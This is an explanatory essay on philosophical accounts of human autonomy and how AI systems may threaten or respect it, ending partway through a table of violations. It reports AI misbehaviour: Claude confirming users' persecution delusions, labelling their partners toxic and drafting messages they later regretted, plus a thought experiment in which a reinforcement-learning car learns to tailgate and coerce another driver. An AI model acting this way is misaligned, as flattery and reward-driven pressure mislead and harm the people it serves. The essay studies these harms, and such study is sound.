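# Human autonomy and artificial intelligence: philosophical accounts of threat and respect

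## What is human autonomy, and what conditions must a person meet to have it?

Human autonomy is a person's effective capacity to act on beliefs, values, motives and reasons that are their own. Cavalli's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* traces the term to the Greek city-state's power to make its own laws (*auto-nomos*). In the eighteenth century Immanuel Kant based human dignity on autonomy, which he understood as the capacity of a rational will to impose the moral law on itself. He held that people owe one another respect because they have this capacity. Philosophers who write about AI mostly mean something broader, personal autonomy, which a person can have or lack in any part of life, from marriage to medical treatment. Its opposite is heteronomy, which means living by someone else's judgement, for example by deferring blindly to a parent or a priest.

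John Christman, a philosopher at Pennsylvania State University, draws two distinctions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) that later disputes depend on. Freedom concerns a person's ability to act, while autonomy in the narrow sense concerns whether the desires behind the act are independent and authentic. (Writers on AI tend to use a wider sense that includes some freedom as well.) Christman also separates basic autonomy, the minimal status of a responsible adult who can speak for themselves, from ideal autonomy, which few people if any attain. A theory that denied basic autonomy to most adults would be mistaken, because that status protects them from paternalism, meaning interference with a person's choice for that person's own good. A person can also be autonomous in some parts of life but not others. For example, a smoker who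 cannot quit may still govern the rest of their life.

European regulations often refer to autonomy, but *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025) finds no agreement on its precise definition. Engineers add to the confusion by using the same word for a property of machines.

### Human autonomy and machine autonomy

Functional autonomy is a system's ability to operate without outside control, and it does not depend on values or reasons. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes it as operating independently of human intervention or guidance, and includes a scale that runs from a system that can do one automated task to one that performs every task without oversight. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an AI agent, a system that pursues tasks by taking actions, to run without its user's involvement.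 A developer can therefore lower an agent's autonomy by making it stop and ask for approval.

Carina Prunkl argues in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI systems?* that the two properties resemble each other only superficially. An unsupervised system lacks the cognitive processes by which a person forms beliefs and values. It also lacks the consciousness and self-awareness that philosophers normally think autonomy requires, though Prunkl leaves open whether some future machine could have them. So a passenger may lose something when a car takes over the steering, but the car does not gain it. Prunkl is replying to the idea that people hand over a fixed stock of autonomy to machines. Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls warned in 2019 that "the growth in artificial autonomy may undermine the flourishing of human autonomy", and Bayouth and colleagues, writing about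 automated vehicles in 1997, spoke of a "transfer".

Delegating tasks to machines might still reduce people's autonomy, even if the machines gain none. Prunkl tests this worry with a case that involves no machine. Sarah is unusually busy, so she asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and tells him to choose what he wants. John decides what to buy, but Sarah gives up no autonomy, because she asked voluntarily and nobody makes her eat what he brings. If Sarah had no time to shop and had to ask, she would depend on John. But people already depend on fire, electricity and each other, and if autonomy meant independence, hardly anyone would have it. Prunkl judges a dependence by whether it is legitimate and morally defensible. She concludes that there is no inherent trade-off between human autonomy and machine autonomy.

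Prunkl grants that an automated loan decision can close off a person's options, and that a recommendation algorithm can keep people on a platform longer than they would approve of on reflection. But she claims that such harms come mainly from a system's use, context and unpredictability, not from its running unsupervised. The shopping case is also an imperfect analogy, because Sarah chose John, whereas a loan applicant does not choose the bank's algorithm. Prunkl touches on this difficulty in a footnote about the demand that "humans" should decide what to delegate. The word could mean users, operators or citizens, with very different results. Functional autonomy may also still accompany harm in practice, since an institution can use a system in many more places if it needs no supervisor.

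### What makes a desire one's own

If autonomy is acting on motives of one's own, a theory of it must explain which motives qualify. The hardest case is a person who embraces subordination. Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, a standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. Nobody forces her, and she seems to have no mixed feelings about it. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, calls this puzzle the paradox of the deferential housewife, a feminist version of the willing slave, and says it is part of the reason philosophers still disagree about what autonomy is.

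Harry Frankfurt's 1971 answer is based on the structure of the will. People have desires, including desires about their desires. A second-order volition is the wish for a particular desire to move one to act. Frankfurt's examples are drug addicts. A Pomona College course page explains that the unwilling addict does not have the will he wants, while the wanton has no second-order volitions. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* says that the willing addict wants to want the drug and would work to regain the craving if it weakened. Gerald Dworkin developed a similar account, in which a person reflects on first-order motives and identifies with them. By this standard, the Deferential Wife is autonomous because she wants to defer and wholeheartedly endorses that desire.

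Critics found the notion of identifying with a desire ambiguous. It can mean merely admitting that one has the desire, as an addict can do with a craving he hates. It can also mean approving of the desire, but then people would lack autonomy over every trait they dislike in themselves. The account also leads to a regress. If oppression can shape a first-order desire, it can also shape the second-order endorsement of that desire, so a third-order endorsement is needed to validate the second, and so on. A person would also pass Frankfurt's test if a hypnotist had implanted both the desire and its endorsement.

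Christman's remedy is to consider the history of the desire. In his 2009 version, a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting critically on how she came to have it. To be alienated from a desire is to judge it negatively or react to it with negative emotion. To halt the regress, Christman adds that nothing may distort the reflection. The hypnotist's victim now fails the test, at least if she would recoil on learning what had happened. The wife passes if she could reflect clearly on her upbringing and not mind how it shaped her.

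Paul Benson objected to an earlier form of this theory with the case of an eighteen-year-old student who excels at her work and has many friends, yet spends a great deal of time and money on her looks because she feels bad about them. Benson argued that she has absorbed the norm so deeply that she would not have resisted it even if she had watched it take hold. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, replies that it is unclear whether victims of the kind of oppression critics imagine meet the conditions for authentic endorsement. This reply saves the theory, but the verdict on the wife now depends on facts about her reflection that nobody can easily check. Her own testimony may not settle the matter either, because people can evidently give sincere reasons for something they did not choose. Cavalli describes an experiment at Lund University in which participants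 picked the face they found most attractive and the researchers handed back a different one. Most participants did not notice and explained the choice as if they had made it, though choosing a face is very different from holding a lifelong value.

Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman all offer procedural accounts, on which a desire with any content can be autonomous if it comes through the right process. Substantive accounts require more. On strong versions, nobody can autonomously want slavery or subservience, and Hill holds that the Deferential Wife fails to treat herself as a moral equal. Critics reply that this confuses ruling oneself with ruling oneself rightly. Weaker versions don't restrict the content of desires but require self-respect, self-trust or a sense of one's own worth. Benson gives the example of an excitable, passionate woman whose physician husband treats her temperament as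 hysteria. She trusts him, and medical authority backs him up, so she stops regarding herself as fit to direct her own life, though she can still reason as well as before. On the weaker versions, the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy if she sees herself this way, whatever she endorses.

Relational accounts of autonomy grew out of feminist dissatisfaction with the ideal of the self-sufficient man. Causal versions describe how upbringing and relationships develop or stunt the abilities that autonomy needs. Constitutive versions make social conditions part of the definition of autonomy. Marina Oshana requires that a person have actual power over the important matters of her life, so a subservient wife fails "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". Conversely, a newly released prisoner who would prefer to go back to jail is autonomous on Oshana's view, provided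 he can reason competently, because nobody now controls him. Andrea Westlund instead requires that a person be disposed to answer to others for her commitments. The wife would answer with her husband's reasons, so she almost certainly fails, but a woman in an equally subordinate position would pass if she took up criticism and responded to it herself.

If good social conditions are part of what autonomy is, oppressed people lack it by definition, and they lose a defence against anyone who would overrule them for their own good. Serene Khader argues in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) that such accounts therefore have perverse implications when the concept is used to limit paternalism. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on why we are judging whether someone is autonomous. An official deciding whether the state may interfere in the wife's marriage has reason to set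 a low bar for autonomy, while someone who wants to know how the wife's upbringing affected her has reason to set a higher one.

### Authenticity and agency

Catriona Mackenzie takes up this point about purposes in her chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), and concludes that autonomy has no single set of necessary and sufficient conditions. She separates three dimensions, which influence one another and which people can have to varying degrees:

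- Self-determination requires the freedom and the opportunities to make choices that matter in one's life.
- Self-governance requires the skills to make and carry out choices (competence) and a set of values and commitments that are really one's own (authenticity).
- Self-authorisation is regarding oneself as entitled to run one's own life, which involves answering to others for one's reasons, attitudes such as self-respect, and recognition from other people.

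If autonomy has these three dimensions, the rival verdicts on the Deferential Wife need not contradict each other. Frankfurt's verdict concerns her self-governance, Oshana's her self-determination and Westlund's her self-authorisation. Whether she is autonomous overall remains an open question because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is unclear which dimensions are necessary or sufficient for autonomy.

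*Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2022) brought a simpler scheme to AI policy, with two conditions for autonomy, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values and motives are her own and not the product of manipulation or distortion. Agency means that she can act on them, which requires freedom and meaningful options.

Prunkl wanted to bring order to guidelines that all supported autonomy but differed in their aims. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI opposed "unjustified coercion, deception, or manipulation". The OECD promoted a "capacity for human determination", the European Group on Ethics called for control over autonomous systems and knowledge about them, and Floridi and Cowls wanted to protect human decision-making power. The Association for Computing Machinery left the term undefined in its code of ethics.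 On Prunkl's reading, those who fear manipulation and deception are defending authenticity, and those who want people to keep control over decisions are defending agency. The two require different practical measures. A rule against covert targeting of voters, for example, does not give the passenger of a driverless car authority over the car. Coercion fits this division less neatly. The Expert Group lists it alongside deception, but it can leave a person's values intact and stop her acting on them, so it fits better under agency.

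Prunkl's concept of authenticity corresponds roughly to Mackenzie's self-governance, and her concept of agency to Mackenzie's self-determination. Mackenzie's self-authorisation has no counterpart in Prunkl's 2022 scheme, so a woman who has good options and values of her own, but does not think herself entitled to choose, would still count as autonomous under it. Prunkl borrows Christman's test for authenticity and concludes from it that watching what users do is not enough to show whether a system manipulates them. Someone must also find out whether they endorse their decisions when they can reflect critically.

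### Where competence belongs

Competence covers the abilities that self-government needs, such as understanding, reflection, planning and self-control. Mackenzie places it beside authenticity, under self-governance. In 2022, Prunkl listed the loss of competence under agency and said it might happen when people routinely outsource medical, social or financial decisions to AI. By 2024, she had moved competency conditions, such as minimal rational thought, self-reflection and adequate information, to what she called the internal side of autonomy, alongside authenticity. She left the external conditions of freedom and opportunity under agency.

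The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), arranges the conditions for autonomy in another way. The Report is a synthesis of research that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Prunkl is one of its two lead writers. In its section "Risks to human autonomy", competence underpins both authenticity and agency, because a person needs it to endorse her reasons with understanding and to carry out what she has chosen.

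Whether competence belongs to agency or to authenticity affects what a loss of skill means for autonomy. If it belongs to agency, a person who can no longer judge a loan offer still has her own values and only has trouble acting on them, so a good AI adviser could make up for the loss. If it belongs to authenticity, the adviser cannot make up for it, because the person has become less able to form and examine the values the adviser ought to serve. This damage also makes Prunkl's reflection test unreliable. A user whose ability to reflect has weakened may endorse whatever the system suggested, and a survey of users would not reveal the problem.

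The Report's placement looks the most defensible of the three, since examining a wish and planning how to fulfil it draw on overlapping abilities. It implies that a right to override a machine will not help people who cannot judge when to use it. It also makes evidence harder to interpret, because a measured decline in competence does not by itself show whether a person's values, her actions, or both have suffered. The boundary is also unclear, since Bengio and colleagues include "ability" in their definition of agency and acknowledge that research on human-AI interaction lacks a consensus definition of autonomy.

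### One decision in four versions

Ines, a hospital bookkeeper, is deciding whether to leave her job and train as a teacher. Suppose the hospital's staff app tracks when she is tired and anxious and then shows her stories of colleagues who left and regretted it. She comes to want to stay. She could still leave, because a training place is open and she has savings, and she reasons as well as ever. But she would reject her wish to stay if she learned how it arose, so she does not meet the authenticity condition for autonomy.

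In a version of the case without the app, she wants to teach for reasons she has held since her twenties, and she has worked out the cost and the timetable. But every college within reach uses the same automated screening, which rejects her because of a gap in her employment record, and she cannot appeal. She stays where she is because she has no other option, so her agency has failed even though nothing is wrong with her values or judgement.

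Now suppose the place is open and no one has tampered with her wishes, but for years Ines has let an AI assistant settle her budgets and plans. She can no longer compare two pension offers or keep a plan in mind for a month. She asks the assistant whether to leave and follows its answer. Her competence has failed, but it is less clear whether competence can fail without affecting the other conditions. Prunkl's 2022 list would class this as a loss of agency. On the Report's arrangement, her wish to teach is also at risk because, although she formed it while her judgement was sound, she could not properly reconsider it today.

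In the last version, Ines meets every condition. She knows her reasons, the place is open, and she has gone through the figures, leaving the dull arithmetic to the assistant. She decides to stay at the hospital. Autonomy did not require her to leave or to do every sum herself. If she instead stayed because her husband prefers it and his preferences always settle such matters, the theorists would disagree again. For Frankfurt, the decision would still be hers if she wholeheartedly wanted it that way. Oshana's answer would depend on what would have happened if she had decided to go.

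## How can AI distort what people want or stop them acting on it?

AI systems can damage authenticity by shaping what people believe or want, and agency by restricting what they can do. Prunkl's examples of damage to authenticity are manipulation, adaptive preference formation, and deception together with the beliefs people adapt to it. Her examples of damage to agency are lost opportunities, lost freedom, paternalism, and lost competence.

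### Manipulation

People use the word "manipulation" for many things, from guilt trips to subliminal advertising. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence. On this account, manipulating someone means intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking herself what was affecting her choice.

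Manipulation is hidden, unlike persuasion and coercion, which usually happen in the open. A persuader offers reasons that the other person can weigh. A coercer restricts someone's options until only one is reasonable, and that person normally knows she is being coerced. A manipulated person misunderstands her own motives at the time, and feels used if she later finds out. Deception is manipulation by planting a false belief, as when someone who wants his partner to clean the house lies that her mother is coming to visit. But a manipulator can also play on guilt or temptation without planting a false belief, or present true information in a way that triggers a known bias. Susser and colleagues count a nudge as manipulative only if it is hidden and exploits a psychological weakness, so a nutrition label is not manipulation.

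Digital technology makes this kind of influence easier because companies can infer a person's weaknesses from her data and adjust what she sees in real time. Users also stop noticing an interface once they are used to it. A psychiatrist's advertisement on a health website is ordinary information. Susser and colleagues would call it manipulative if it appeared only to people whom the advertiser suspects of depression, and only at the hours when they feel worst. They also cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which described an ability to detect when teenagers felt "insecure", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements.

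Manipulation can lead a person towards ends she has not chosen, or make her act for reasons that are not her own. Susser and colleagues hold that it does some harm even when she benefits. If someone secretly steers a man into exercising, he will be healthier but will understand himself less well. They accept that a large enough benefit could outweigh this harm, for instance if manipulation were the only way to save a life.

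### Adaptive preferences and beliefs

An adaptive preference is one a person has adjusted to fit the options on offer. Jon Elster's example, from his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, is a hungry fox who cannot reach some grapes he wants. He decides he does not want them and ignores them from then on. Elster regards this process as non-autonomous. Feminist philosophers took up the idea because people who live under oppressive norms often come to embrace them, as the Deferential Wife may have done.

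Recommender systems, which predict what a user will like and choose what to show her, could produce the same effect. A music app shows a listener a small part of its catalogue, treats what she picks as evidence of her taste, and uses it to decide what to show her next. Some filtering is unavoidable, because nobody could browse the whole catalogue. Prunkl adds that automation bias, people's tendency to favour a computer's suggestions, might reinforce the adaptation.

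As evidence, Prunkl cites three laboratory experiments from *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013). In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known television comedy and rated it out of five stars. The researchers told some of them that a recommender system expected them to give it 4.5 stars and told others 1.5, but had made up both numbers. Viewers who saw the high number before the episode gave it 3.48 stars on average, compared with 2.78 for those who saw the low number and 3.22 for a control group that saw no prediction. When the researchers described the system as an early test version, the gap between the high and low groups shrank to 0.25 stars and was no longer statistically significant.

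In the second experiment, with 197 people, the researchers used a real recommendation algorithm and raised or lowered its predictions by 1.5 stars for some viewers. On average, viewers who saw a raised prediction gave ratings 0.40 stars above the algorithm's true prediction, and those who saw a lowered one gave ratings 0.12 stars below it. In the third, 61 people rated jokes, and each star of distortion moved their ratings by about 0.35 stars.

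These results are good evidence of anchoring, the drift of people's judgements towards a number they have just seen. They are weaker evidence of adaptive preferences, because the researchers did not take any option away. It is also unclear how much the viewers' liking changed. Showing the prediction after the episode worked about as well as showing it before, which suggests that it affected how people turned an opinion into a number, not how much they enjoyed the show. A later experiment by members of the same team measured how much people would pay for songs. Each extra recommended star raised the price by 10 to 15 per cent, according to the Carlson School's page on Shawn Curley, one of the researchers. This makes it harder to dismiss the effect as a quirk of rating scales, although people may also have to make up a price on the spot. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, by Adomavicius,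 Bockstedt and colleagues, found that graphical ratings distorted people's judgements less than numerical ones, but no design removed the bias.

Even if recommender systems produce adaptive preferences, philosophers disagree about whether that is a loss of autonomy. On a procedural account like Christman's, it depends on whether the person would feel alienated from the preference after reflecting on its history. Prunkl considers a woman from an ethnic minority in the United States whose feeds constantly promote the culture and beauty standards of the white majority. The woman may feel alienated, or she may change her tastes or her view of herself. Prunkl argues that the filtering undermines the woman's autonomy on Christman's account even if she does not object, because it distorts her reflection. The woman usually cannot change the pattern of recommendations or see what the system left out.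 A substantive theorist can reach the same verdict by arguing that the options themselves were morally inadequate.

Prunkl's argument may apply to too many cases. A child whose town has one small library cannot see what the librarian left out either, but few people would say that her love of the books she found there is not her own. Adapting to limited options can also be sensible, as when a violinist injures her hand and grows to love teaching. The threat to autonomy seems to depend on whether a person could find the missing options if she looked, and whether someone profits from her not looking. If so, a search box or an unfiltered feed would address part of Prunkl's worry, but only for users who suspect that something is missing.

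Beliefs can adapt in a similar way. Prunkl's example is social media algorithms that amplify conspiracy theories. Users may end up misinformed even if the platform's staff never lie to them, because the algorithm selects which of other people's claims they see. This damages authenticity less directly. A father who refuses a vaccine for his child because of a false rumour is still acting on his own concern for the child, but he would probably reject the decision if he knew how he had come to believe the rumour.

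### Lost opportunities, lost freedom and paternalism

AI can threaten people's agency without changing what they want. Prunkl's example of lost opportunity is racially biased software that keeps people from getting health care. The journal *Nature* reported in 2019 that this problem affected millions of Black people. A patient denied treatment this way still wants it, and may have excellent reasons, but she may never learn that a different score from the software would have got it for her. Although the cause is hidden, this is not manipulation, because the software limits her options without influencing her decision.

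AI can restrict freedom directly, as when an army deploys drones, or indirectly, by making mass surveillance cheap. Surveillance can restrict freedom without blocking any particular act, since some people will stay home from a protest if they expect cameras to identify them. Prunkl argues that in such cases, how an institution deploys a system matters more than how engineers built it, so rules about design can only partly succeed. She also says that policymakers have the political task of deciding which freedoms and options are essential to autonomy, and must be open about any trade-offs. People already disagree, for example, about whether content moderation on social media violates free speech.

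Of the threats listed, paternalism has the least evidence behind it. In 2022 Prunkl thought that fully paternalistic AI was mostly "future talk", though critics had already raised the concern about health apps. Her later example is a semi-autonomous car that takes control when the driver begins a manoeuvre it classifies as too risky. The driver keeps his values and judgement but cannot act on them, whether or not the interference is justified. Paternalism can damage authenticity as well as agency, since a health app could influence users by secretly playing on their fears.

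### Tools and AI agents

So far, most of the influence has come from people who use AI for their own purposes. Prunkl calls AI a tool in such cases, and an agent when the system itself works out how to reach a goal. Her example of a tool is a 2014 experiment in which researchers altered Facebook users' feeds to show mostly positive or mostly negative posts from friends. Users who saw more negative posts then wrote more negative posts themselves. Prunkl counts this as manipulation because the users did not know about the experiment and it exploited their empathy. The researchers chose the method in advance and used software to apply it to many people.

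Prunkl takes her example of an AI agent from a thought experiment by El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017). Two self-driving cars are on a country lane too narrow for overtaking. Adam, in front, is nervous and often brakes, which delays Beatrix behind him. But he does not brake when her car is very close, because he is afraid of a collision. Beatrix's car uses reinforcement learning, so it tries out actions and repeats those that earn a reward, and it earns more for a quicker journey. It could therefore learn to tailgate Adam so that he stops braking, although neither its programmers nor Beatrix told it to. Prunkl describes the result as coercion. This fits the distinction Susser and colleagues draw, because Adam can see the car in his mirror and knows why he is not braking.

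Prunkl treats the distinction between tools and AI agents as a matter of degree, because most systems are partly both. Beatrix's car is also a tool for getting her home. The Facebook software made a very small choice when it picked which cheerful or gloomy post to show each user. YouTube's recommendation algorithm is harder to classify. The company wanted to show relevant videos but could not easily measure relevance, so it used watch time instead. The algorithm learned that increasingly extreme and conspiratorial videos kept people watching. YouTube's programmers probably did not intend this, but the company had a commercial interest in tolerating it.

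The YouTube case is also hard to fit with the definition of manipulation as intentional influence. If nobody at the company meant to exploit viewers' weaknesses, then nobody manipulated them, at least until someone noticed and left the algorithm running. Yet the viewers were in much the same position as if someone had planned it. It is therefore useful to ask separately what an influence does to a person and who is to blame for it. Prunkl concludes from this distinction that limits on how people may use a system address its role as a tool, but that its behaviour as an AI agent also requires safety work during development.

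### Evidence from conversations with Claude

Chatbots combine several of these mechanisms, because they supply information, give opinions and draft what people go on to say. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain list Anthropic as their affiliation, so they were studying their employer's product. The team used Claude models to classify the conversations, which protected users' privacy but makes the results hard for outsiders to check, although the team published its prompts and rating scales.

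The researchers looked for three kinds of potential distortion:

- Reality distortion is the risk that a user comes to hold false beliefs. A severe case is one where Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information.
- Value judgement distortion is the risk that Claude's values replace the user's own. In severe cases the user systematically leaves moral judgements to it.
- Action distortion is the risk that a user's actions do not express her values, because she has left decisions or personal messages to Claude. In severe cases she does this across many parts of her life.

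These categories overlap with Prunkl's idea of authenticity, but Sharma and colleagues also require accurate beliefs. They don't consider what options a person has, so even a prisoner could count as empowered within his situation. We can therefore learn little from their figures about lost opportunities or lost freedom.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer, appearing in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

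In the reality cases, Claude's errors were mostly in agreeing with users, and it seldom invented things. Some users described ordinary coincidences as proof that someone was persecuting them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". In the value cases, users asked Claude to judge their partners, and it called the partners toxic or narcissistic. In the action cases, it wrote complete romantic messages, sometimes with instructions on when to send them. Most users asked for this help and few pushed back, so these exchanges look very different from an advertiser secretly targeting someone.

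Sharma and colleagues distinguish the potential for harm from actual harm. They compare the potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates a risk even if the doctor never abuses it. They also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as regret or actions based on false beliefs. They found signs of reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018 per cent, but none of value judgement distortion. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and frequently regretted it. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." Sharma and colleagues think their figures probably understate the harm, because they saw each conversation in isolation and a user who regrets a message may never return to say so. However, the classifier made mistakes, and users of other chatbots may behave differently.

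The study was observational, so it cannot show what the same people would have believed or done without Claude. For causal evidence, Sharma and colleagues cite Cheng and colleagues (2025), who had people discuss real conflicts in their lives with AI models. Those who talked to a sycophantic model, one that flatters and agrees, became less willing to repair the relationship. This is closer to a change in what people want than a shift in star ratings is, though it doesn't show what they later did.

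### Can users' own reflection settle the matter?

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This finding bears on Prunkl's proposal to test whether users endorse their decisions on reflection, although Sharma and colleagues did not run that test.

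These conversations would be acceptable if approval were the standard, but a thumbs up takes a second and requires no reflection, so it is closer to the behaviour Prunkl distrusts than to the endorsement she asks for. In the same sample, conversations with signs of actual action or value judgement distortion, which often included regret, got a much lower share of thumbs up than average. Users can evidently like a reply in the moment and not endorse it later, which supports Prunkl. This matters because companies often train chatbots on human ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one model used to score answers in Anthropic-style training, and found that selecting its highest-scoring answers neither increased nor reduced distorting replies by much.

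Regret is an imperfect guide, however. A user has a reason to disown borrowed words that led to a break-up, but may never think again about borrowed words that won him a date, even if they were equally inauthentic. The users who had adopted false beliefs are a harder problem. Their conversations got more thumbs up than average, and most of these users still held the beliefs. If asked to reflect, they would probably endorse what they had done, because they would be relying on beliefs that Claude had helped to form.

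Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, turn this difficulty into a general objection. (Hancock was also one of the researchers behind the Facebook experiment.) They imagine an app called Breakthrough, which helps its users to escape social convention and live only by motives they fully endorse. Cordula, an eager user, drops several old friends, whose friendship now seems merely conventional to her, and trains for a triathlon. She reflects on her choices and endorses them, but Klenk and Hancock think that the app has manipulated her. They conclude that a manipulated person can still qualify as autonomous on accounts that rely on reflective endorsement. Their general reason is that manipulation could enter at any step by which a person comes to endorse something, which is a form of the regress that troubled Frankfurt's account.

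The example is less convincing than the regress. Cordula chose the app and knows its purpose, so by Susser and colleagues' definition it manipulates her only if it hides how it influences her. Christman would add that her endorsement counts only if nothing distorts her reflection. That answers the objection in theory, but to apply the test, a researcher would first have to know whether the app had distorted her reflection, which is much of what the test was supposed to find out.

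The researcher also can't just compare Cordula's present wishes with her original ones. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, point out that behaviour forms preferences as well as expressing them. An AI assistant that acts for Cordula every day could hold her to her old tastes, because that makes her easier to predict, or keep changing them to hold her attention. The paper leaves open what would make a change in preferences legitimate.

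The test can still be useful if researchers change the conditions under which people reflect. They could tell a random half of an app's users how it chose what to show them, what it left out and who benefited. After some weeks without the app, they could ask all the users whether they stood by their decisions. If a smaller share of the informed users did, the influence had probably depended on concealment. This would not end the regress, because people always reflect using values that others, including their parents, have shaped. If a user disowns a choice once she learns how it came about, there is strong reason to think the influence was illegitimate. Her continued endorsement would be weaker evidence that the influence was acceptable, especially if the app has also shaped the standards by which she judges it.

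## Can an AI system respect a person's autonomy?

People can respect or violate one another's autonomy, and we can blame them for violating it. Software can affect a person in the same ways, but it has no conscience and cannot have obligations. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) argue in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* that software can still meet or fail a moral standard. They first explain what there is to respect.

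### The parts of autonomy

Their model of autonomy has five parts:

- Capacities are the abilities to form values and act on them, including abilities a person has not yet developed.
- Requirements are the duties that these capacities give other people, and the person herself.
- Respect from others is their recognition of her as someone who runs her own life.
- Self-respect is her own recognition of the same fact.
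- Exercise is actually living by her own judgement, and not by whim or blind deference.

Outside resources such as money, legal rights, culture and information make autonomy possible without being part of it, just as oxygen does.

The duties depend on a person's capacities, not on whether she already lives autonomously. Suppose a community brings up its girls never to decide anything. If only autonomous people had a right to respect, the girls would have no grounds for complaint, because their upbringing would have deprived them of the right as well as the autonomy. Laitinen and Sahlgren avoid this result by counting undeveloped potential. On their account, everyone above a threshold of ability has the full right to self-determination, and a child or disabled adult below it has a right to take part in governing her own life.

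Respect from others helps to cause autonomy, since children need recognition to develop their abilities. Laitinen and Sahlgren also accept the constitutive relational view that such respect is part of autonomy itself. When other people respond to a person's capacities by respecting her, they create a relationship in which her decisions count. Two women might have equally good judgement and equal self-respect, but one woman's family treats her decisions as hers to make, while the other's ignores what she decides but never gets in her way. If respect were only a cause of autonomy, the two women would be equally autonomous, but on this model the woman whose family ignores her decisions lacks part of her autonomy.

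A critic could reply that she lacks respect, which is a different good, and the paper gives little argument against this. But the model avoids Khader's objection that relational accounts leave oppressed people without a defence against paternalism. A woman nobody respects still has her capacities, and so keeps her right against interference. On this model, even if a bank's software treats a customer impeccably, any respect she receives must come from the people who run the bank.

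### From duties to ought-to-be norms

The central argument has five steps:

1. Only moral agents, who can bear responsibility for what they do, have duties.
2. Current AI systems are not moral agents.
3. A thing without duties can still fall under an ought-to-be norm, a standard for what it should be like. Hearts ought to pump blood and clocks ought to show the time. A stopped clock has done nothing wrong, but it is defective.
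4. The content of the norms for AI comes from the people it affects. To find it, we ask what a moral agent in the system's place would owe them. Since a person ought not to manipulate a customer, a sales system ought to be such that it does not manipulate her.
5. Designers, sellers, users and legislators have the matching duties. Similarly, clockmakers ought to make clocks that work, and a shop ought to warn customers about unreliable ones.

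Sahlgren and Laitinen's blog post *What does it mean for AI systems to respect human autonomy?* compares three obstacles on a Sunday walk: a pushy salesperson, a fallen tree and a broken delivery robot. All three obstruct the walker equally. She can blame only the salesperson, but the robot, unlike the tree, is not as it ought to be.

The comparison with clocks shows only that a norm can apply to something without duties. A clock should keep time because that is what clocks are for, but a norm of respecting autonomy cannot come from a system's purpose in this way, since a gambling app that exploits addicts may be doing exactly what its makers built it to do. Laitinen and Sahlgren accept this, and treat autonomy as a limit on how a system may pursue any purpose. The moral force of that limit comes from the person whose autonomy is at stake.

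### Do these norms add anything?

A robot can violate the norm that it ought not to block the path even when its makers have met their duties. Careful engineers may release a system that fails in a way nobody could have foreseen, but the system is still defective and someone has a reason to repair it. A sceptic could say that the norm is just short for "its makers ought to build a robot that doesn't block the path", but that would leave out such cases. We can also use the norm to call YouTube's algorithm defective even if nobody intended to manipulate viewers.

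However, a norm has no effect unless someone has a duty to satisfy it. When one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it, all three can agree that the product is defective, yet each can deny responsibility for the defect. Laitinen and Sahlgren list the kinds of people who share responsibility but give no rule for dividing it. Their norms are useful for judging systems but do little to settle such disputes.

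The test in step 4 also overlooks scale. A friend who tells you which candidate she prefers does nothing wrong, but a chatbot that told 100 million people its preference could swing an election. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its AI models to behave, suggests correcting for this by having Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and treat its reply as a policy for all of them.

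Laitinen and Sahlgren leave open whether some future AI system could be a moral agent. If one were, it would have literal duties, we could blame it for failing to meet them, and its respect could presumably form part of a person's autonomy. What it owed that person would change little, because that depends on her rather than on the machine. But it might have claims of its own to weigh against hers. Laitinen and Sahlgren presume that machines lack the right to self-preservation that allows a human bystander not to sacrifice herself to save others. Simulating moral agency would not be enough, so a chatbot does not respect someone merely by writing "I respect your decision."

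### Violations and justified paternalism

Laitinen and Sahlgren list eight ways to violate autonomy, each with a norm for people and a matching one for machines. Five of them appear here, with examples mostly from the blog post. All the norms are prima facie, meaning a weightier reason can override them.

| Violation | Example | What the system ought to be like |
|---|---|---|
| Direct interference | A delivery robot blocks a pedestrian | It leaves her free to act |
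| Nudging | A feed constantly and opaquely adjusts what a user sees | It can openly declare its influence when she asks, so that she can accept it or not |
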